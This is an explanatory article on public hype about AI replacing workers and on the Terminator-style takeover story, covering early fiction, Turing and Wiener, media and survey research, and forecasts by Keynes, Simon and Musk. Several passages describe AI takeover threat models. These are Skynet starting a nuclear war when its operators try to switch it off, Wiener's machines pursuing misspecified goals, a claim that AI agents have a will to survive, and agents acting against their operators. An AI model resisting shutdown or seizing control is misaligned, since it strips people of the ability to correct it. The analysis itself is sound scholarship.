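# Public hype about machines replacing humans, and the claim that machine learning will not bring a Terminator-style takeover

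## The two popular stories and the sceptical reply

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do things that require intelligence in people, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Two stories about its future are popular. In one, machines take over work and leave people either free of drudgery or without a living. In the other, machines take power, as in *The Terminator*. Computer scientists often reply that both stories misunderstand the technology. They say the software behind today's AI is a tool for repetitive tasks and has no wish to rule anyone, and that talk of a robot uprising distracts from existing harms. Both stories and the outline of the reply are older than the electronic computer.

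### Terms

Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. An early example is the learning checkers program that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up quantities such as pieces won and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight that the programmer has fixed, and then plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also stops from time to time to review the record of past games, works out which weights would have been most closely associated with winning, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such a program could clearly outplay the person who wrote it.

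A modern language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, has billions of weights, and its makers no longer choose the list of quantities themselves. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well across a very large body of text, and further training makes it more likely to give answers that people prefer or that pass some check.

On its own, a trained model only turns an input into an output, such as a scan into a label. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Builders usually make one by putting a model in a loop. The model proposes an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input, until the task is finished or something stops it. An agent that has been given the access can delete a file or send an email, which a model that only labels scans cannot do, and it may do so while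 nobody is watching.

A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan, and a job is the bundle of tasks that one person does. Radiologists read scans, but they also confer with other doctors, decide which scan to order next and answer for mistakes. A machine that beats people at one task may therefore leave the job as it is, change it, or let three people do the work of five. Forecasters often go wrong by assuming, without noticing, that a machine that can do a task can do the whole job.

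Here, hype means public claims about a technology, hopeful or fearful, that go beyond the evidence available when they are made. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) similarly defines hype in AI research as any claim about performance or capability that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. Under both definitions, whether a claim is hype depends on its support at the time, so a wild guess that comes true is still hype and a careful forecast that fails is not.

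Takeover means a situation in which AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot take it back. The second condition matters most. A bank that lets software approve its loans has handed over many decisions, but this is not a takeover because the bank can switch the software off and go back to loan officers.

### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two Cambridge researchers who study how people imagine intelligent machines, reviewed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts what they found into four hopes, each paired with the fear it can turn into. With a colleague at the BBC, they then asked 1,078 people in the United Kingdom which of these eight hopes and fears they had come across in the media or in conversation. The percentages in the table come from that survey, reported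 in *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019).

| Hope | Had heard of it | Fear | Had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets people live far longer | 19% | Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 13% |
| Ease: machines do the work that people would rather not do | 53% | Obsolescence: machines make people redundant | 55% |
| Gratification: AI meets every desire, including for company | 16% | Alienation: people come to prefer machines to each other | 20% |
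| Dominance: AI gives its owners military power over others | 30% | Uprising: the machines become more powerful than people | 44% |

The story about work combines a hope, ease, with a fear, obsolescence. Both concern a machine doing what a person used to do, and they differ over whether the person gains by it. The *Terminator* story is about an uprising, usually by a weapons system that turns on its owners, so it shows the hope of dominance going wrong. These two hopes and two fears took the top four places in the survey. The 55% for obsolescence does not measure views about jobs alone, though, because the wording respondents saw also covered relationships and socialising. The researchers put this down to an oversight.

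Cave and Dihal see control as what separates each hope from its corresponding fear. Their scheme classifies what people imagine, which they warn may be "quite detached from the reality of the technology". The scheme gives no reason to think any of the eight outcomes is likely or unlikely.

### The uprising story before the films

Tales of artificial servants go back at least to the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has attendants made of gold, as the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) recounts. The idea that machines as a class might displace humanity came later, after Darwin. Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, read *The Origin of Species* and in June 1863 sent a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. In the letter, included in his *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler observed that machines had developed far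 faster than animals or plants had, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler's machines are placid compared with those in the films. They have no ambition or jealousy, and they never fight. Their rise is a takeover by the definition above, but it happens without an uprising, because each improvement suits some human interest and more people every day spend their lives tending them. Once in charge, they treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, since they still need someone to feed and repair them. Butler ends with a deadpan demand for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun.

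Two years later Butler wrote to the same paper to correct "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself. He now argued that machines are extra limbs of the human body, and that it was a mistake to treat them as creatures with a future of their own. The view that machines are mere tools is thus nearly as old as the fear of them.

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes a talk that Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, gave to a Cambridge debating club in about 1867. Marshall imagined a machine whose brain was a set of wheels joined by bands. A band tightened whenever its two wheels turned together, so the machine learned to associate one thing with another. If such a machine made copies of itself with small variations, the copies best at finding fuel would run longest, and the machines would evolve by natural selection. George Eliot took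 up the theme in 1879 and added mass unemployment, bringing the two popular stories together in one piece of writing.

Karel Čapek's play about artificial workers, published in 1920 and first performed in 1921, gave English the word "robot". In the English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the factory's manager, Domin, admits that robots will put all the world's workers out of their jobs. He predicts that within ten years goods will cost practically nothing, poverty will end and people will live only to perfect themselves. A colleague assures a visitor that the robots have "no will of their own", and Domin says that bolts and screws would rebel sooner than robots would. By then, workers in America have revolted against the robots, people have given the robots guns to use on the workers, and governments have used robots as soldiers.

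The robots themselves revolt because Dr Gall, the factory's head physiologist, has changed the formula for a few hundred of them to make them more like people. One of these, Radius, announces that he wants to be "master over people". The managers were therefore right only about the robots they had originally designed. Gall had earlier worked on giving robots a sense of pain, something close to a survival instinct, for the purely commercial purpose of protecting stock, because a robot that feels nothing puts its hand into the machinery and breaks its fingers.

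Turing and Wiener moved the story from fiction into science. The computing pioneer Alan Turing prepared a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), in which he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as they do in *Erewhon*, the novel Butler developed from his letter. Nine years later, Wiener disputed the popular view that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in, and that a machine must therefore stay under their command. He cited the checkers program, whose programmer could neither foresee its tactics nor beat it.

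Wiener warned that a machine could do harm just by following its instructions, without ambition or resentment. A bottle factory programmed to maximise production may bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner notices. A machine that learns strategy from war games may choose a strategy that wins on points but loses the country, if the rules for winning leave out what the country cares about. Wiener argued that because machines work faster than people can follow, the owner may realise too late that they should be turned off. He concluded that people should therefore be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

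He also saw a contradiction in the wish for a perfect servant, because a slave clever enough to be really useful will not be wholly obedient. In *The automaton chronicles*, Cave and Dihal (2018) find the same tension throughout the robot stories, in which inventors want beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

These early versions contain at least three ways people could lose control of machines. Čapek's robots acquire a will and rebel, Butler's machines become indispensable, and Wiener's do exactly what their owners asked. An argument against one of these may not apply to the others.

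### The sceptical reply as three claims

Sceptics tend to run several arguments together. They are easier to assess apart.

The narrow-tool claim holds that machine learning handles only limited, repetitive tasks and so cannot replace or overpower people. Thais made a careful argument of this type in 2024. Language models did well on some tests of reasoning and much worse than people on others, and research had traced some of the good scores to statistical quirks in the test material. Thais concluded that the models' proven abilities gave little reason to predict that they would soon replace human writers. She allowed that employers with enough financial power might replace writers anyway. Sceptics often miss that a firm can cut jobs because it believes in a tool, whether or not the tool works well. Her conclusion concerned the models of that time, so anyone who makes the narrow-tool claim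 has to argue it again for each generation of systems.

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, makes the no-drive claim, which holds that AI will not seek power because it did not evolve and has no survival instinct. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), reached a similar view. He takes intelligence to be skill at attaining goals, whatever they are, so being clever does not by itself make anything want to conquer. That seems right, but if goals come from outside, the danger depends on which goals people supply and how well they state them, which was Wiener's worry.

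At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience of political and business leaders that AI agents had acquired a will to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) doubts this and suggests that such stories serve as advertising for the industry. It attributes people's fear to the idea of desire in a machine rather than intelligence.

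The distraction claim holds that talk of takeover draws attention away from nearer harms. Cave and colleagues suggested a mild version after a quarter of the people who described AI for their survey mentioned robots. They thought this picture might lead the public to worry about armed robots when it should worry about algorithmic bias, meaning software that treats some groups unfairly. The conjecture is reasonable, but the survey did not measure whether people who fear robots care less about bias, and each concern might just as well increase the other.

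Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. If machines learn to do most office work but never seek power, the narrow-tool claim is false, the no-drive claim is true, and work may end without an uprising. Even if AI stays narrow, a general staff could cause a catastrophe by connecting a system with no will of its own to its missiles and giving it a badly chosen rule for victory. The distraction claim is about public attention, so even proof that takeover is possible would not refute it, because one real danger can draw attention away from another. The narrow-tool claim is meant to answer both popular stories, while the no-drive claim addresses only the takeover story, since machines without ambition could still take people's jobs.

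### Ways for a forecast to be wrong

Predictions about AI fail in different respects, and early forecasts about self-driving cars were wrong about timing and scale. Thais recalls that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015, and that the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia said in 2017 that it was achievable "right now". Driverless taxis did reach paying customers in several American cities, but years later than such statements implied and in far smaller numbers.

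A forecast can also be right about the date but wrong about the method. Wiener mentioned friends in the field who expected a machine to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, earned a master's rating in 1983, within that period. It relied mainly on special hardware to search huge numbers of positions, and hardly used the kind of learning Wiener had been discussing. Anyone who took the forecast's success as evidence for learning machines would have been mistaken.

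The eight cases ahead run from an essay that the economist John Maynard Keynes published in 1930 to warnings, made in September 2026, of human extinction. Each is included because it contains a claim that can be compared with later evidence, such as a date, a share of jobs, or a kind of work supposedly beyond machines. They are well-known cases and not a random sample, so the share that proved right would not give the odds on the next prediction. Predictions of extinction can be checked only in part, because nobody could wait for the outcome and then score them. The usable evidence concerns whether the steps that would have to come first are happening, such as AI agents acting against the instructions of the people who run them.

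## The Terminator in the news and in public opinion

Many AI researchers believe that films and newspapers have frightened the public. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* reports interviews with ten researchers in the UK and eight in Canada. Nine of those in the UK and four of those in Canada brought up exaggeration, and one researcher complained of a "culture of reporting" AI as if it came from the films.

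Colin Garvey, who did anthropological fieldwork among AI researchers, heard this complaint so often that he named it the Terminator syndrome. Weber (2025), in *Public Images of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the three assumptions Garvey found in it: coverage of AI is overwhelmingly negative, this coverage directly determines public opinion, and irrational fears drive that opinion. Researchers can settle whether coverage is negative by counting articles, but whether it shapes opinion is harder to establish and takes surveys and experiments.

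### The film and its image

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) hardly shows Skynet, the AI system that sets off its plot. A soldier from the future describes it in a few lines of dialogue as a network of defence computers that the American military trusted to run everything. Skynet became intelligent, judged all people to be a threat, including those on its own side, and started a nuclear war to exterminate them. By 2029 the survivors are close to winning, so Skynet sends a robot assassin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back to 1984 to kill their leader's mother before she can have him. The assassin has a metal skeleton under living skin. The 1991 sequel gives the exact minute when Skynet becomes self-aware. It also adds a motive for the war, which Skynet starts to defend itself when its operators panic and try to switch it off.

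These films left an image of a machine that suddenly wakes up, hates people and has a human shape. In the plot, Skynet treats people as a threat to remove more than it hates them, and it begins its war with missiles, not human-shaped robots. But the human shape is easier to illustrate, because people recognise a metal skull with red eyes and a computer network is hard to photograph. A takeover needs none of these features, and Butler's placid machines took over without them.

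Paul Scharre, a weapons analyst quoted by the Estonian defence institute ICDS (2018), was "continually struck" by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons. He wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if Cameron had never made the films.

### What newspapers print

Garvey tested his first assumption, that media coverage of AI is negative, on well over 3,000 articles. About a quarter were negative about AI, and most were neutral or positive. He and a colleague later analyzed news from 1956 to 2018 with a Google sentiment analysis program, which scores a text as positive or negative based on its wording. They again found no support for the assumption.

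That shows "overwhelmingly" is wrong, at least up to 2018. But the method cannot measure how often articles describe a Terminator-style takeover. A program that scores wording may rate a calm article about human extinction as neutral and an angry one about biased hiring software as negative.

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected every mention of AI from 30 years of the *New York Times* and paid online workers to rate how optimistic or pessimistic each one was. Optimism outweighed pessimism throughout. The subjects the newspaper linked with AI changed with the technology, from space weapons in 1986 to chess in 1996, search engines in 2006 and driverless vehicles in 2016.

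Some news coverage of AI is alarming. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a June 2023 *Time* cover with the words "The End of Humanity", and a headline with the words "Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator". In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) examine nearly 70,000 recent headlines and argue that the news is spreading fear of AI. They think even a small number of frightening headlines can have large effects. This is compatible with Garvey's count, because a reader may remember the one frightening article in four and forget the rest. But it is a claim about how news affects people, which a collection of headlines cannot show.

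The more serious newspapers seem to have avoided the hype. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies were cautious in tone and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. Their stories were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. In these newspapers, leaving out independent voices tilted a story towards hope, which is the opposite of what the scientists complain about.

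Pictures in news about AI might frighten readers even when the text does not. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 images from 589 articles with AI in the headline or subtitle. The articles came from six German national newspapers and magazines, including *Der Spiegel* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, and were published in 2019 or in the twelve months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Three coders recorded the objects in each image. People made up 44% of the objects in 2019 and 45% in 2022/23, and were usually the protagonists of the article. Robots fell from 16% to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%.

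A smaller share of AI images showed robots in the later period, but the number of robots rose from about 35 in 2019 to 67 because the six titles printed more than four times as many AI images. Nearly all of the 67 had a human form. A regular reader could therefore have seen more humanoid robots than before and concluded that they were everywhere, although about nine images in ten had none. The robots tended to appear in articles on reinforcement learning, where they made some sense because this method of training by reward is common in robotics. Only 8% of the articles on text and image generators had a robot picture.

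These are quality titles, and the researchers left out tabloids after finding few illustrated AI articles in them. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also report that earlier studies of other outlets had different results. One found people in 72% of the AI images in the *New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*. Another, an automated analysis of news articles gathered by the website AI Topics, found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. The complaint about robot pictures is therefore fair to only some outlets.

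### Whether films change beliefs

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States about AI on screen and in reality. Asked what images AI brought to mind, 647 chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. The *Terminator* series was unrealistic according to 49% of respondents and realistic according to 35%. Those who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world.

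The researchers did find a link between believing that AI could take over the world and thinking that entertainment depicts AI realistically. Of the 455 respondents who thought the depictions were realistic, 108 (24%) believed a takeover was possible, compared with 33 of the 175 who disagreed (19%). On those four counts alone, a gap this size would arise by chance about one time in five. The paper reports a much stronger significance level (p = 0.005), which may come from a test that included undecided respondents. Even a solid link would not show which belief influences the other, since someone who already expects a takeover may find the films realistic for that reason. Respondents who found the depictions realistic were also more optimistic about the future of AI than those who did not, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that films scare their audience.

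Before the survey, the team showed clips from *Terminator 2* to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant thought a doomsday realistic, though not one like the film's. That person feared an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another", which would wreck the world while trying to optimise some product, much like Wiener's bottle factory but on a larger scale.

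In Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe an experiment that tested whether wording and reminders of science fiction change opinion about autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and used the term "killer robots", favoured by campaigners for a ban, in only some versions of the questions. Half the sample were asked which science fiction films and programmes they had seen and then for their view on the weapons, while the other half were asked in the reverse order. Neither the term nor the reminder of the films changed opinion in the sample as a whole.

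People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the difference was larger when the film questions came first. The researchers controlled the order of the questions but not people's viewing habits, and keen viewers may differ from other people in ways unrelated to robots. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether or not its name mentioned killer robots, and concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever they are called.

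Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that public support for these weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. Giving the weapons a scary name, by contrast, did not change people's opinions.

In a thesis, Obozintsev tested whether a "Pandora's box" frame, which presents AI as something that may escape control once released, changed people's opinions of AI in general. It had almost no effect. But participants' answers in their own words suggested that their understanding of AI was based partly on killer robots and threatening computers. Films may therefore influence how people picture AI without determining their opinions of it.

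Surveys of the public also leave out defence officials, a smaller audience whose views may matter more. In *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, Reynolds (2023) collected remarks by American defence officials. In 2016 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" about machines that can kill and whose decision-making nobody can follow. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". Reynolds fears that such talk feeds an arms race and draws attention away from more mundane applications already in use, such as software that processes data for choosing targets. The remarks prove that officials refer to the films when they explain themselves, but not that the films changed a decision.

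### A test of the distraction claim

Reynolds's worry is a military version of the distraction claim. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made the general version in its title, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether describing AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, distracts people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate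 harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ only in content.

In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this wording mixed up two judgements, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be "if it were to occur". They used all of these questions in the third. If the distraction claim is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

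| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (scale of 1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (scale of 1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. For immediate harms, five of the six changes in the table are increases. Most are too small to distinguish from chance after accounting for the 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and only the +0.18 clearly passes that test.

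The −0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that looks like distraction, and it just missed the usual significance threshold after the correction (p = 0.051). The effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one picked at random. On this evidence, reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or misinformation, and Cave and colleagues' conjecture that fear of robots reduces concern about bias looks doubtful.

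The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, soon after people had read them. Respondents could also rate everything highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Much of the argument was about these institutional effects. By 2023, the talk of existential risk that critics wanted to push aside had reached the White House and Downing Street. Testing whether it distracts institutions would require comparing what governments and funders did about present harms before and after they took up extinction, which no headline experiment can do.

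### What the public now expects

Most Americans expect artificial intelligence (AI) to lead to fewer jobs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The survey asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years (Pew Research Center, 2026). Of those surveyed, 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024, while 5% expected more, 10% expected not much difference and 14% were unsure. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, the largest increase of any age group.

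The question does not measure whether respondents think fewer jobs would be a bad thing, so someone who looks forward to working less would give the same answer as someone who dreads unemployment. Another question in the survey suggests that dread is more common, since 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life and 9% felt more excited than concerned. In November 2021 the figures were 37% and 18%.

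The *Terminator* films alone cannot explain that change, because they had been around for decades when it began. Nearly all of the net rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when concern went from 38% to 52%. ChatGPT had just reached the public, and the press was running headlines about extinction. The polls cannot separate these two influences.

People outside the United States also expect AI to cause job losses. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert and colleagues, 2026) reports that overall pattern across 37 countries surveyed by Pew. Opinion was more open in July 2019, when Google and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries. Job loss was already a worry, but *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most common view was that AI could turn out well or badly depending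 on what happened. Some of the newest worries have little to do with job loss or a machine takeover. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Pew survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026, reports sharp rises in the share expecting AI to harm the environment and school education.

Only a minority of people have expected an AI takeover. In 2020, Nader and colleagues asked people "What can AI do?" and allowed multiple answers. 51% chose "replace human jobs" and 19% chose "take over the world". Saying that AI can do something is weaker than predicting that it will, and the survey came more than two years before ChatGPT. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi's participants also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms. They rated the impact of both about the same, so they were less concerned about extinction because they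 thought it less likely. Such ratings of concern could change quickly if people came to think extinction more likely.

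## The promise of a life without work, from Keynes to Musk

Most Americans now expect AI to eliminate jobs. People have often presented such a loss as good news, promising that machines would produce so much that people would no longer have to work for a living. The factory manager in Čapek's play promised that robots would end poverty within ten years. Keynes made the promise more carefully in 1930, a group of American academics and activists built a political programme on it in 1964, and Elon Musk repeated it several times in 2026.

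### Keynes's forecast for 2030

Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) at the start of the Depression, to persuade readers that the slump was hiding a long rise in prosperity. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high. Because growth compounds, this takes only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. At 2%, income grows to about 7.2 times its starting level in a century. Keynes did the same calculation for the world's capital equipment and got seven and a half.

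Keynes assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since 1930. His income forecast has still held up well. American output per person is now more than seven times its 1930 level, according to the US national accounts, while Britain's has grown four- or fivefold.

The forecast about work was much less accurate. Keynes thought people would be unhappy with nothing to do, so they would share the remaining work, and three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would be enough to keep them content. Around 1930, full-time workers in Britain and the United States worked about 47 or 48 hours a week. American private-sector employees now average about 34. Germans, who have some of the shortest hours in the rich world, work about 1,340 hours a year, or 26 a week averaged over all 52 weeks.

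Working hours were never falling fast enough to reach Keynes's fifteen-hour week within a century. That would have taken a fall of about 1.2% a year from 48 hours a week. The US National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress found in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that average yearly hours had been declining by 0.3% to 0.4% a year. At that rate, a 48-hour week shrinks to 32 to 36 hours after a century, close to what happened, and reaches fifteen hours only after three or four centuries.

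Keynes saw the main difficulty with his forecast of a fifteen-hour week. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because they want to be above their neighbours. He conceded that the relative needs might be insatiable, but based his conclusion on the absolute ones. In *Revisiting Keynes*, a collection of essays on the forecast, Pecchi and Piga describe his people of 2030 as having no desire to consume for its own sake. An average American could probably produce a 1930 standard of living in well under fifteen hours a week, but hardly anyone wants to live with 1930 medicine and plumbing. Some things, such as a house near good schools, also go to whoever can pay most, so a family that cuts its hours while others don't will be outbid.

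Higher wages also have two opposing effects on how much people work. They let people afford more free time, but they make each hour off cost more in lost pay. Keynes counted on the first effect and neglected the second.

Another explanation, from Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, is that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. This probably accounts for some of the gap, but it can't account for all of it, because highly paid people, who could best afford to stop, often work the longest hours. People also took much of their new leisure by starting work later in life and retiring for longer, which weekly hours don't measure.

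Keynes called the fear that accompanies this promise "technological unemployment", meaning that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they could find new uses for it. He considered the problem temporary and worried more about what would follow. He expected that people bred for struggle would then have nothing to struggle for and would suffer something like a general "nervous breakdown".

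### The automation scare of the 1960s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence is best known from his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and no machine could clean a hotel room or hold a conversation by then.

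Simon's forecast about technology failed badly, but he didn't predict a life without work. He expected people to keep jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving, and services where meeting face to face matters. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose a machine does accounts ten times as fast as a person and lays bricks twice as fast. If machines are scarce, their owners will use them for the accounts and people will lay the bricks, even though the machine is better at both. Gray (1970), reviewing the book for a student newspaper, reported that Simon called himself a technical radical and an economic conservative.

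Comparative advantage gives people something to do, but it doesn't guarantee that they can live on what they earn. Nobody will pay a bricklayer more than it costs to have a machine lay the same bricks, so if machines become cheap and plentiful, wages may fall too low for anyone to live on, even if there is still work for everyone.

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that took the opposite view of the economics. Its three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Americans got the right to consume through the income from their jobs, and the committee argued that cybernation broke this mechanism. In its view, machines could now produce almost without limit and needed ever less labour, so a growing number of people would have no wages to buy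 the output. Firms would then sell less and employ even fewer people. The committee proposed an adequate income for every individual and family "as a matter of right".

The committee cited figures to support this. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, and unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade. The committee estimated that more than eight million people wanted work, twice the official count. It attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts.

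Congress set up the automation commission that August, and it reported in February 1966. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the car workers' leader Walter Reuther. They found that output per hour in the private economy had grown 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and about 3.2% a year since 1947. Without farming, the later figure was only 2.5%, so the increase was not a break with the past.

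The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and attributed unemployment to slow growth in output. If workers produce 3% more per hour and the labour force grows by 1.5%, output has to grow by about 4.5% to keep everyone employed, or slightly less if hours are falling. Between 1953 and 1960 American output grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 growth recovered to just over 4.5%, helped by tax cuts from 1964, and unemployment fell to 4.1% by the end of 1965, even though machines had kept improving. The Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, puts unemployment at 3.8% in the month of the report.

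The commission's chairman acknowledged that military spending on Vietnam was also pushing unemployment down, so the recovery was not a controlled experiment. But within two years demand had risen fast enough to employ everyone, which the memorandum had claimed was impossible. Private employers created tens of millions of jobs over the following decades.

The commission also made an early version of the distraction claim, saying that talk of a productivity glut "diverts attention from the real problems of our country and the world". Simon agreed in a letter to The New York Review of Books (1966), where he called automation a "bogeyman" and said people should worry instead about population, poverty and the bomb. He also gave average incomes of $14,000 for 1986, $28,000 for 2006 and $112,000 for 2046, doubling every twenty years, or growing 3.5% a year. Real income per American has grown at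 closer to 2% a year.

Although the commission and the committee disagreed, they favored similar policies. The commission recommended a guaranteed minimum income for families and public jobs for people no one else would hire. It looked only ten years ahead, so its success is weak evidence about machines that can do most of what people do, which did not exist in 1966.

### Musk's forecasts

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025 that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*, reports that he also expected money to become irrelevant. In June 2026, as SpaceX's stock market listing made him the first trillionaire, he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that AI and robots would run out of things to do for people, according to Fortune (2026).

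Musk went into more detail in a July interview, reported in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. He said AI and robots would eventually do most digital and physical jobs, leaving human work "optional". He predicted that within ten years there would be such abundance that money would lose its meaning. People would receive a "universal high income", and governments should "issue people cheques", he argued, because falling prices would be a bigger problem than rising ones. This income would pay for a comfortable life, whereas a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is usually meant to cover necessities.

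On 29 September, outside the White House with President Trump, Musk promised everyone in the world better medical care than he now gets himself. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, reports that a journalist called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered that jobs would change, as they always had, and recalled the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand. In October, a clip resurfaced in which he predicted that AI would take over desk jobs "like lightning", while skilled trades would last longer. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Will Take Over Desk Jobs 'Like Lightning' in Resurfaced Clip* (2026) contrasted this with research by the International Labour Organization, which suggests that AI will transform most of the jobs it affects rather than eliminate them.

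Some of these statements fit together if they refer to different periods. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance'*, takes Musk to mean that demand for labour could stay strong during a transition, and jobs could certainly change for ten years before becoming optional. But the bank clerks are a poor example for Musk. Their occupation disappeared, and they or their successors found other work because the new machines could only calculate. If machines can do most digital and physical jobs, the next generation of clerks will have far fewer jobs to move into.

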